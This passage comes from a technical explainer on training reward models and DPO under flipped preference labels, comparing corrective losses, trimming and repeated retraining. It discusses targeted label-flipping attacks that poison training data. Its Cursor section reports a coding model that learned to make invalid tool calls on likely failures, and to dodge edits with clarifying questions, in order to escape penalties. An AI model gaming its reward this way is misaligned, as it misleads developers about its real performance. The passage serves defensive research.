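Trim-K did best against the attack that chooses flips with the largest possible effect, but that attack flips exactly the pairs Trim-K removes. Trim-K removed only 42% of the pairs flipped in the targeted attack, and trimming alone did worse than no defence. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement against the targeted attack, and adding trimming lowered the divergence by only a further 9%. Robust DPO, which corrects for random flips at a known rate, was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones.

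Smaller experiments on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each, suggest when the defence's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. All the flips were targeted. The divergences cover only two answers per prompt, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
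| Same | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Same | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Same | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty roughly halved the damage, and trimming added little. At 5%, the methods with the penalty ended up about twice as far from the clean model as undefended DPO did. They matched undefended DPO at around 10% on SHP and between 10% and 20% on the other two datasets. With the penalty, Soft-Trim-K and Trim-K gave nearly the same results.

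### When K is wrong

The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but too high a K makes the developer throw away good data. On clean SHP data, setting K to 30% of the pairs gave a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. If a developer retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far, K has to cover the flips in every batch.

In practice, the guess for K mattered less than the theory suggests, mainly because trimming did little. With 20% of labels flipped on SHP, Trim-K with the penalty had a divergence of 0.039 when K was zero and 0.036 when it was 32%, compared with 0.074 for plain DPO. Without the penalty, a higher K usually increased the divergence, which on HH-RLHF rose from 0.082 to 0.110 over the same range.

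Yang and colleagues also tried choosing K by comparing each trained model with the clean one on held-out pairs. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at least as high as the true share of flipped labels, so the K that works best is a poor estimate of how many labels an attacker flipped. This method also requires a clean model, which a developer under attack doesn't have.

All of these tests used linear models on features from a small, frozen text encoder. In a network that trains more than its last layer, the shift a flip causes changes as the weights change, so scores computed beforehand become outdated and the guarantee does not apply. In a preliminary test with a small nonlinear layer and 30% targeted flips, Trim-K with the penalty still lowered the divergence from 0.213 to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps brought it to 0.106. Nobody has shown the same for a full-sized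 reward model.

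## Choosing a training loss

A developer who has estimated the flip rate can build it into the training loss. Of the losses that do this, forward correction has the best test results. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it raised win rates by 2 points on average compared with the ordinary reward model loss when the original labels were used, and by more than 8 points when 40% of them were flipped. Symmetric losses protect against random flips without an estimate, but the sizes of the rewards they produce mean little. If labels are inverted systematically, the developer needs a method that can give a particular annotator, batch or topic its own flip rate.

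### Losses that use an estimated flip rate

Let η̂ be the estimated flip rate and ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) the ordinary loss. Label smoothing treats every label as probably right instead of certainly right:

(1 − η̂) ℓ(Δ) + η̂ ℓ(−Δ).

With η̂ = 0.2, this loss is lowest at Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so raising a pair's margin beyond that increases it. This limits how firmly the network can memorise a wrong label. But smoothing adds to the compression of margins that flipped labels cause, because on average it has the same effect as flipping a further share η̂ of the labels at random. If the true margin is 2 and 20% of labels are flipped, a network trained with the ordinary loss learns a margin of 0.99, and one trained with smoothing learns 0.56.

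Backward correction subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

[(1 − η̂) ℓ(Δ) − η̂ ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2η̂).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues introduced this correction for classifiers in 2013, and robust DPO applies it to DPO. The corrected loss is unbiased because the effects of random flips at rate η̂ cancel on average, leaving the ordinary loss on correct labels.

The cancellation needs several labels on the same or similar pairs. For a single label, the corrected loss has no lower bound. At η̂ = 0.2, it still falls by about 1/3 for every extra unit of margin when the margin is large. Most pairs have only one label, so a network that can memorise them can keep lowering the loss by raising every margin, including those of flipped pairs. Training for one pass or limiting the size of the rewards controls this growth.

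Forward correction, which Patrini, Rozza and colleagues described for classifiers in 2017, changes the prediction instead of the loss:

−log[(1 − η̂) σ(Δ) + η̂ σ(−Δ)].

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, allowing for flips. The "unbiased reward model" loss of Wang and colleagues, −log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)] with a = η̂/(1 − η̂), differs from the formula above only by a constant. At η̂ = 0.2, the loss on a pair always lies between 0.22 and 1.61, so no single label can dominate training. With the right flip rate and enough labels, forward and backward correction both learn the true margin.

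### One strongly contradicted pair

Suppose the reward model scores the answer labelled better 4 points below the other one, so the margin Δ is −4. The slope of each loss at this margin shows how strongly this label affects training. A negative slope means that training raises the margin, towards the recorded label. The table assumes a flip rate of 0.2 and also gives the slopes at two other margins.

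| Loss | Slope at Δ = −4 | At Δ = 0 | At Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.98 | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Label smoothing | −0.78 | −0.30 | +0.18 |
| Backward correction | −1.32 | −0.83 | −0.35 |
| Forward correction | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.01 |

With the ordinary loss, the contradicted label pushes the model at almost full strength. This does nearly as much damage as one label can if the label is flipped, but it is the correction the developer wants if the label is correct and the model was wrong. Smoothing weakens the push by about a fifth in both cases.

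Backward correction pushes the model a third harder than the ordinary loss does. The model therefore learns more from a correct but surprising label, but a flipped label also does more harm. Only the stronger pushes from correct labels on similar pairs offset that harm. An attacker chooses targeted flips so that they won't be offset, which is presumably why robust DPO did so badly against them.

With forward correction, a label that contradicts the model this strongly has almost no effect. A flipped label does little damage, but the model learns from a correct one at about a twentieth of the ordinary speed. If the model's rewards are right and a fifth of labels flip at random, 93% of such labels are flipped, so a small update is appropriate. It is less appropriate on a new topic, where the model's rewards may be wrong.

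At Δ = 4, where the model's ranking already matches the label, smoothing lowers the margin towards 1.39, while backward correction keeps raising it.

### Measured gains

Wang and colleagues compared all these losses on the two small models and two datasets described earlier. They tested the reward models by using each one to choose the best of 20 answers. The table shows the average change in win rate, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary loss at the same share of added flips.

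| Loss | Reward model, 0% | 20% | 40% | DPO, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | +0.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 | −3.0 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Backward correction | −1.1 | +1.4 | +3.0 | +7.5 | +9.9 | +15.4 |
| Forward correction | +2.3 | +4.4 | +8.5 | +9.6 | +15.3 | +17.1 |

Forward correction improved the reward models in all twelve cases, by 0.2 to 14.3 points. On the original labels of UltraFeedback, it improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 4 points and a Qwen model of the same size by 10. Backward correction worsened the Llama model by 5 points and improved the Qwen model by 10.

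These gains may be larger than a typical pipeline would see. Wang and colleagues trained for three passes over the data instead of the usual one, which gave the ordinary loss more time to memorise wrong labels. They also tried three settings for each corrected loss, while the ordinary loss had none to tune. This tuning can't be the main explanation for the gains, because smoothing was tuned the same way and gained almost nothing.

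The large DPO gains on the original labels may also arise because correcting for flips enlarges margins, which has much the same effect as lowering β. Wang and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries. With no added flips, forward correction gained 11 and 14 points on summaries, where the penalty was stronger, and 5 and 8 on dialogue. A developer might get part of this gain by lowering β.

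### Is it harmless to assume too high a flip rate?

Nobody knows the true flip rate exactly, so it would help if overestimating it were safe. Wang and colleagues claim that it is safe with forward correction. They recommend a = 0.8 as usually sufficient, which corresponds to an assumed flip rate of 44%.

Their proof assumes that careful annotators would *always* prefer the better answer. The correct margin is then infinite, and the loss still leads there when the assumed rate is too high. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, true margins are finite. If a share q of the recorded labels favours A, forward correction looks for the margin at which

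σ(Δ) = (q − η̂) / (1 − 2η̂).

When q is above 1 − η̂, the right-hand side exceeds 1, and training pushes the margin up without limit. The table shows the margin learned with forward correction when the true flip rate is 10% and labels are plentiful. Backward correction has the same solution.

| True margin | Assumed rate 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.07 | No limit |
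| 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 3.23 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.42 | 2.00 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At the recommended setting, the learned margin has no upper limit for any pair whose true margin is above about 0.28. The better answer in each pair still scores higher, so the claim holds for the order of two directly compared answers but not for the size of the difference. In practice, the network's capacity and the length of training determine the learned margins, so slight preferences can look as strong as overwhelming ones.

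The experiments don't test this distortion, because they choose the best of 20 answers, which uses only the order of the rewards. Wang and colleagues assumed rates between 29% and 44%, well above the 16% that typical agreement between annotators implies, and forward correction still did better than the ordinary loss on the original labels.

Forward correction also improved results in full reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The win rate rose from 55.0% to 60.3% on the original labels and from 48.5% to 56.5% with 40% of the labels flipped. However, standard GRPO divides the rewards by their spread within the group, and the groups here had only two answers. With two answers, this division removes the size of the reward difference and leaves only which answer scored higher.

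Overestimating the flip rate is therefore probably harmless for rejection sampling, but a low estimate is safer for reinforcement learning that uses the sizes of rewards. With a true margin of 2 and a true flip rate of 10%, assuming 5% gives a margin of 1.65, assuming 15% gives 2.67, and assuming 20% lets the margin grow without limit.

A high assumed rate also makes the loss flatter. At a = 0.8, its steepest slope is only 0.056, compared with 1 for the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues offer a version multiplied by a constant (17.9 here) so that developers don't have to raise the learning rate. In their DPO tests, this version was less sensitive to the choice of a.

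### Symmetric losses

As a approaches 1, forward correction turns into a scaled copy of the sigmoid loss, σ(−Δ), which needs no flip rate at all. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant:

L(Δ) + L(−Δ) = K.

With random flips at rate η, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − η) L(Δ) + η L(−Δ) = (1 − 2η) L(Δ) + ηK.

With a symmetric loss, flipped labels shrink the loss and shift it by a constant, but the same reward function still has the lowest loss. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) used this property to make deep classifiers robust to label noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reward models and DPO.

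The sigmoid loss has a slope of −0.02 at Δ = −4, so a strongly contradicted label has even less influence than under forward correction. The ramp loss, which is also symmetric, falls linearly from 1 to 0 between Δ = −1 and Δ = 1 and is flat elsewhere. A pair with a margin below −1 contributes no gradient, so a correct label can't fix a large mistake by itself.

Symmetric losses don't recover the sizes of rewards. The sigmoid loss, for example, is lowest at an infinite margin whether 51% or 99% of labels favour A. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for the trained language model to earn a higher average true reward than the reference model. This guarantee is modest, because a model can meet it and still favour a wrong answer. In the earlier example of the fluent wrong answer, training on compressed rewards also improved on the reference model, but the wrong answer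 stayed ahead by 5.7 to 1.

Their first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit as the better "answer". They trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs, long enough to memorise many wrong labels. The ordinary loss reached 90% accuracy on new pairs with no flips, 74% with 20% of labels flipped and 58% with 40% flipped. The sigmoid loss reached 91%, 86% and 69%. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − Δ, is also symmetric but reached only 78% with no flips.

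They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with DPO for one pass over 20,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the change in win rate relative to ordinary DPO, in points. The blended loss, from *ROPO*, combines the sigmoid and ordinary losses.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
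| Label smoothing | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Backward correction | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Blended | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +2.6 | +4.6 | +2.9 |
| Sigmoid | +1.3 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +3.0 | +5.2 | +5.2 |

The sigmoid loss helped at every flip rate and did not hurt performance on the original labels. The blended loss did about as well on HH-RLHF. The published version of the work, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), describes the performance of symmetric losses as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods.

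Backward correction had no effect here, although it helped DPO a great deal in Wang and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is the single pass over the data, and another is a mistake in the code. The appendix of the 2025 version adds the correction's second term instead of subtracting it, which turns the correction into label smoothing with a larger learning rate, though the proofs have the right sign. If the code followed the appendix, this comparison did not test backward correction.

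### Errors that run more in one direction

Most of these losses assume that labels are flipped at the same rate whether the first or second answer is better. Nishimori and colleagues argue that this isn't a real restriction for preference data. Swapping the two answers in a pair and reversing the label doesn't change the margin for the recorded preference, so it doesn't change the loss. A developer could therefore swap a random half of the pairs this way without affecting training, and both error rates in the noise transition matrix would then equal the average of the original two.

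The argument works when the errors depend only on an answer's position, as when tired annotators click on the left one, but not when they depend on something the reward model can detect. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. Even if the answers are swapped, a reward model can identify GPT-4's by its style.

This can go wrong when annotators' errors depend on length. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 45% of pairs. As in the earlier example, annotators wrongly reject it in 5% of these pairs and wrongly prefer it in 30% of the others. The labels then favour the longer answer in 59% of pairs. A simple model that relies on length should learn to prefer shorter answers, but it will learn to prefer longer ones with either a symmetric loss or the ordinary loss. The proof shows that the *average* error rates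 match after swapping, then applies a theorem that requires the errors to be unrelated to the content of the answers. Nishimori and colleagues list this requirement among their limitations.

### R³M's outlier terms

R³M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, assumes that a few labels are badly wrong and the rest are sound. With a correction δ to a pair's margin, at a price of λ (between 0 and 1) per unit, the loss is

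−log σ(Δ + δ) + λ|δ|.

Training alternates between setting each correction δ to its best value, the larger of zero and ln(1/λ − 1) − Δ, and updating the network with the corrections held fixed. Because the formula gives δ without a separate search, the extra computation is negligible.

Substituting the best correction back into the loss shows that the method caps the slope at λ. With λ = 0.5, the slope for a pair at Δ = −4 has magnitude 0.5 instead of 0.98, and the slope is unchanged for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The cap protects against a few extreme labels, but even a very implausible flipped label still has the maximum slope, so the effects of many flips in the same direction add up.

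A low cap also distorts small preferences. With λ = 0.2, a pair on which 51% of labels favour A gets a margin of 1.44, compared with 0.04 under the ordinary loss. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate but must choose λ.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots, with labels from a known reward function. They corrupted the labels in three ways, including making mistakes more likely when two clips of movement were about equally good, and imitating short-sighted annotators who give more weight to the end of a clip. R³M did better than ordinary training on every robot and with every kind of corruption. They also used a DPO version of R³M to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on dialogue and summaries. With Claude 3 as the judge, it beat ordinary DPO on both tasks, both with the original labels and after some were randomly flipped.

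### A flip probability for each pair

*FA-DPO*, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses forward correction but replaces the single rate η̂ with a separate flip probability for each pair. A small logistic model predicts this probability from the two answers' lengths, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and their current rewards. Training first fits this flip model using the language model's existing preferences between answers, then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model.

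If the predicted flip probability is 0.5, the pair has no influence on training. Above 0.5, the loss's slope changes sign, so training pushes towards the answer the annotator rejected. Losses that use one fixed flip rate below 0.5 can't do this.

To test it, the researchers flipped labels according to features of the pair instead of at random. The table gives the accuracy of the implied reward after training Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback.

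| Loss | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Backward correction | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels flipped, both fixed-rate corrections were close to guessing, while FA-DPO's accuracy was only 2 points lower than on the original labels. FA-DPO also improved the answers, with a win rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was 2 points higher than ordinary DPO's at 20% flips and 12 points higher at 40%. With Mistral-7B, the gains were 16 and 24 points. On the original labels, Pythia's win rate was practically the same for both methods.

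The test suited FA-DPO well because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO uses to model them. They flipped a label only where their model's output was at least 0.8, so the flips followed an almost exact rule that FA-DPO could learn and then reverse. They did make the task harder by giving FA-DPO's flip model only the lengths of the answers. Real annotators' errors are surely less regular, and with purely random flips there would be no rule to learn, so FA-DPO would reduce to ordinary forward correction.

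In tests on a cleaner version of HH-RLHF with 20% of labels flipped, skipping the initial fitting of the flip model lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%, depending on how often training switched between the two models.

A loss that assumes a fixed flip rate can still work under some content-dependent flips. Wang and colleagues flipped labels more often on pairs with similar rewards, at an average rate of 40%, and forward correction still raised a reward model's win rate from 46.0% to 54.6%. Unlike flips that depend on response length, these flips mostly obscure differences that were already small.

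### A reliability for each annotator

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while training the language model. Reliability here means the probability that a label is right, or one minus the annotator's flip rate. For each label, the method computes the probability w that it is correct, from the model's current margin and the annotator's current reliability ρ:

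w = ρσ(Δ) / [ρσ(Δ) + (1 − ρ)σ(−Δ)].

The training loss weights the recorded label by w and the opposite label by 1 − w. Each annotator's estimated reliability moves towards the average w of their labels in the latest batch.

For a contradicted pair at Δ = −4 from an annotator with 80% reliability, w is 0.07. The slope is σ(−4) − 0.07 = −0.05, the same as under forward correction with η̂ = 0.2. When RE-PO is used with DPO or a Bradley–Terry reward model, its slope always equals that of forward correction at the same flip rate, but RE-PO adds a way to learn that rate separately for each annotator. With a 95% reliable annotator, the slope for this pair would be −0.24, about 27 times as steep as with a 60% reliable one, so a reliable annotator can correct the model where a careless one can't.

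Cao and colleagues did not flip any labels, and mainly used UltraFeedback-based data that did not name annotators, so RE-PO learned a single reliability for all annotators. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models, each trained with four methods. RE-PO raised the win rate in all eight combinations, by 3.4 points on average, while label smoothing raised it by an average of 0.1 points. The largest gain from RE-PO was 7 points, from 28.5% to 35.5%, for Mistral-7B with DPO.

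The largest gain depended on the starting reliability. The win rate was 35.5% at 0.9, but only about 31% at 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55. How fast the reliabilities changed mattered just as much. A developer who can't search for the best settings should probably expect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

Training on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 named annotators, with RE-PO instead of ordinary DPO also raised the win rate, from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. There was no comparison with RE-PO using a single reliability for all annotators, so the result doesn't show how much knowing the annotators' names helped.

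### Two models that filter for each other

Collaborative reward modelling trains two reward models side by side. For each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its predictions, and the other model trains on those pairs. A model that filters its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its early mistakes. Exchanging selections reduces this problem as long as the two models make different mistakes.

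Filtering discards good data, because reward models are often wrong themselves. Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of correct labels, and 20% of labels are flipped at random. In every 100 labels, it will contradict 24 correct ones and only 14 flipped ones, so a filter should drop only the labels that contradict the model strongly. Even then, it tends to remove the correct labels the model could learn most from. Training two models also doubles the training compute.

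### Which methods can handle a systematic inversion?

A loss that assumes a single flip rate can make an inversion worse. In the earlier example of a slice with 80% of its labels flipped, the ordinary loss turned a true margin of 2 into −0.99. Forward or backward correction with η̂ = 0.2 gives −2 instead. Flipping 80% of labels at random is equivalent to inverting all of them and then flipping 20% at random. The correction removes the random flips but leaves the inversion, so the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong order.

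Symmetric losses and R³M also end up following the majority of the labels in the slice. Forward correction and the sigmoid loss can at least delay the damage. If the model already ranks the answers in the slice correctly because of what it learned elsewhere, the inverted labels that contradict it produce only small gradients, so the correct order may survive a short training run. But those gradients still move the model toward the inverted order, and it can learn that order after enough passes over the data.

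RE-PO can correct for an annotator whose labels are mostly flipped. If 90% of someone's labels are flipped, RE-PO's estimate of their reliability should fall towards 0.1. Their label on a pair with Δ = 0 then has a slope of +0.4, which pushes towards the answer they rejected, so their labels become useful again. The same method should work for faults in batches, suppliers or scripts if the developer replaces the annotator's name with the batch, supplier or script version. FA-DPO could do the same for an inverted topic or language if its flip model had a feature that identified it. The RE-PO and FA-DPO papers don't test either extension.

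Both methods need a reward model that is mostly right to begin with. As with agreement rates, the labels alone can't rule out the mirror image, in which every reward is reversed and every reliability ρ becomes 1 − ρ. Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds the true reliabilities if the model already predicts preferences perfectly. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method treat the wrong labels as reliable. In a test with simulated annotators and a small model, the estimates stayed close to the true values. Gold items with reliability fixed near 1 would help distinguish the correct solution from its mirror image, provided the fault hasn't flipped their labels too.

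The table leaves out an inversion of the whole dataset, which no loss can detect.

| What the developer knows | Loss to try first | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips are mostly random, the rate is known roughly, and reward sizes matter | Forward correction, with the rate set slightly low | An estimated flip rate | Slow learning from correct labels that contradict the model |
| Flips are mostly random, the rate is unknown, and only the order of answers matters | Sigmoid loss, or forward correction with a = 0.8 | No flip rate | Reward sizes lose their meaning |
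| Flips are random, the rate is known well, and the model is too simple to memorise pairs | Backward correction | An accurate flip rate | Margins grow without limit, and chosen flips do more harm |
| A few labels are badly wrong, for unknown reasons | R³M | A value for λ | Many flips in the same direction still add up |
| Errors follow length or another visible feature | FA-DPO | Features that predict the errors | The flip model may mistake a real preference for an error |
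| Errors follow an annotator, supplier or batch | RE-PO | A name or batch number for each label, and a good starting model | A bad starting model may trust the wrong labels |
| Flips are mostly random, and there is data and computing power to spare | Two models that filter for each other | Two training runs | Both models may learn the same mistake and discard correct labels |

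## What repeated updating changes

Each refresh adds comparisons that can outweigh an earlier mistake. But a reward model that has learned the mistake also changes which answers people compare next, and those comparisons may no longer expose it. Honest labels have the best chance of correcting the mistake if the developer keeps the old comparisons, restarts the language model from the same base each time, and penalises it strongly for moving away from that base. No published experiment appears to have flipped labels across successive refreshes of a language reward model, so the evidence comes from production loops, experiments with clean labels, research on classifiers, and theory.

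### Two production loops

Meta's CharacterFlywheel is the best documented example of a repeatedly updated reward model. In each round, Meta deploys a chat model, selects conversations from its traffic, and has trained annotators compare pairs of replies. It then uses all the comparisons collected so far to retrain a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B. The reward model scores replies for rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Its scores also affect which prompts Meta uses, because the team prefers prompts whose replies get low or widely varying scores. Wrong scores can therefore affect the next round through both the chat model's training and the choice of prompts.

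Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. In static chats, annotators judged the last reply of an existing conversation. In interactive chats, they talked to the model themselves and judged each turn.

| Newest batch in training | Chats | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Static | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
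| October | Static | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | Static | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | Static | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| September | Interactive | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | Interactive | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | Interactive | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | Interactive | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model was tested on the next batch, which it had not seen, and scored 56–62% on static chats and 50–55% on interactive ones. Random guessing would score 50%. After that batch was added to the training data, accuracy on it rose to 72–74% for static chats and 63–67% for interactive ones. Accuracy on older batches barely changed, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping their annotation guidelines nearly constant.

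Noisy test labels explain part of the low scores. In a separate experiment with three annotators per pair, one of Meta's reward models matched 60% of single labels but 71% of the labels on which all three annotators agreed. Noise can't explain the jump after retraining, because it affects the old and new models' scores on a batch alike. The jump shows only that the new model learned the batch's labels, which may be wrong. A batch with every label inverted could produce a similar jump.

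Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, much more frequently, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before deployment. In a live comparison, this process raised the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. This is a company's account of its own product, not a published test of a separate reward model, and it does not involve preference pairs.

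Cursor's training of Composer shows how a small choice in data processing can act as a reward. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the model succeeds on 30% of hard tasks. Trying such a task scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0, so training favors the invalid call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

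In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed the editing rate falling steeply and changed the reward. Neither case involved a flipped label, but the missing negative feedback had much the same effect as wrong feedback. A filter that discards suspicious preference pairs can have the same effect if most of the pairs it drops are complaints about one behaviour.

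### One inverted batch under three policies

Suppose a developer has collected eight equal batches of preference labels, and a faulty script flipped every label in the eighth. The damage depends on which batches the developer uses in each refresh. The table gives the share of flipped labels at the eighth and later refreshes, and the margin the reward model learns at the eighth refresh if the true margin is 2.

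| Data used | Inverted share at refresh 8 | At refresh 9 | At refresh 12 | Learned margin at refresh 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All batches | 12.5% | 11.1% | 8.3% | 1.30 |
| Last four batches | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Newest batch only | 100% | 0% | 0% | −2 |

The reward model still ranks the better answer higher when it is trained on all the batches or the last four. Training on only the newest batch reverses the ranking, but the flipped labels drop out of the training data at the next refresh. These figures assume that every batch compares similar answers and that the reward model starts from the same base each time. Continuing to train the previous reward model on the new batch alone would give a result in between, depending on how much of the old ranking survives.

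A longer fault changes the comparison. If the script stays broken from the eighth batch onwards, inverted labels become the majority at the fifteenth refresh with full accumulation, but at the tenth with a four-batch window. If the developer repairs the script before the sixteenth batch, honest labels regain the majority at the seventeenth refresh with full accumulation and at the eighteenth with the window. By the nineteenth refresh, the window contains no inverted batches, while the accumulated data keep theirs indefinitely. A developer who stored a batch number with each label can reverse or delete the inverted labels after discovering the fault.

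Accumulating batches also offers little protection early on. If the first batch's labels are flipped, that batch makes up half of the data at the second refresh and a third at the next.

Experiments with clean labels also favour accumulation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reward modelling and reinforcement learning with a 410-million-parameter language model. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators, so they could measure the true reward of each answer. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far produced better language models than training it on the newest batch or on a fixed-size sample from every batch. All three methods did much better than a single round, in which heavy optimisation eventually pushed the true reward below zero. Since none of the labels were flipped, the advantage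 of accumulation presumably came from having more data.

Wolf and colleagues also kept the reward model from each round and combined the models' scores by averaging them or taking the lowest. Averaging was no better than using the latest model alone, at least with their smaller reward models. Taking the lowest score, which is meant to be cautious, performed nearly as well as full accumulation with larger ones, but it could fail badly with an inverted batch. Suppose seven models score a good answer +1 and a bad one −1, and a model trained on the inverted batch does the opposite. The average scores are +0.75 and −0.75, which preserves the order. The lowest score is −1 for both answers, so a single inverted batch makes them indistinguishable.

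### Why 12.5% can be misleading

The 12.5% counts every comparison equally, but older ones may say little about the newest model's answers. Let w be the value of an old comparison relative to a new one for judging those answers. The effective inverted share is then

1 / (1 + 7w).

It is 12.5% if w is 1, about 22% if w is 0.5, 50% if w is 1/7, and 74% if w is 0.05. This is an inference about how the batches interact, and no published work seems to have measured w.

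Meta's figures suggest that w can be small. A reward model that had learned from the September batch, and presumably earlier ones, scored 50.3% on October's interactive comparisons, so the old data gave almost no guidance on them. Ye and colleagues found that two ordinary chat models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, gave hugely different probabilities to the same answers, with the logarithm of the ratio averaging 456. Successive versions of one model are surely closer than that, but Ye and colleagues conclude that the coverage condition in their theorem for a fixed dataset probably fails in practice.

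On the other hand, w can't have been zero in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, because old comparisons improved the result. Their best method also restarted the language model from the same base in every round, which would have kept its answers more alike across rounds than in a pipeline that builds on the last release.

The value of old data probably also varies by slice. Suppose a company launches its chatbot in a new language just before the eighth batch. Each of the first seven batches has 400 comparisons in that language, and the eighth has 10,000. If the eighth batch is inverted, 12.5% of all labels are flipped, but the rate in the new language is 78% (10,000 of 12,800). A true margin of 2 becomes −0.92 there, so the reward model learns the wrong order in the language where its newest data matter most.

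*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to an earlier language model's answers gives an inconsistent estimate for the current one, so more of the same data will not remove the error. To correct this, the paper proposes repeatedly retraining the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted by how likely the current language model is to produce the answers. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

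The weights also concentrate the influence of flipped labels. If 1% of the pairs have 100 times the weight of the others, they account for about half of the total weight. If the labels on all of those pairs, and no others, were flipped, the nominal flip rate would be 1% but the effective rate would be about 50%.

### How a wrong reward changes the next comparisons

When a wrong reward makes faulty answers common, they also become common in the next batch of comparisons. In many pairs, both answers then have the fault, so people's choices between them give no information about it. If a share f of answers has the fault, only 2f(1 − f) of randomly drawn pairs contain one answer with the fault and one without. This is half of all pairs when f is 50%, but about 2% when f is 99%.

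Meta's chat models often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and its reward model was biased towards English replies. Suppose the inverted batch in the previous example causes the same bias in the new language, so that the reward model scores English replies 0.92 higher. Suppose also that half of the base model's replies are in English and that careful annotators prefer the user's own language 88% of the time.

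With a weak penalty of β = 0.2, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an English reply by e^(0.92/0.2), or nearly 100, so 99% of replies are in English. As a result, only about 200 of the ninth batch's 10,000 honest comparisons in the new language compare an English reply with one in the user's language. The first eight batches contain 1,400 honest and 5,000 inverted comparisons of that kind, so the inverted ones still outnumber the honest ones and the reward model still learns the wrong preference.

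The effect of later updates depends on where the language model starts. The table gives the number of useful honest comparisons in each later batch if the developer retrains the reward model on all the data every time.

| Starting point for the language model | Batch 9 | Batch 10 | Batch 11 | Batch 12 | Batch 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model every time | 200 | 310 | 540 | 1,220 | 3,600 |
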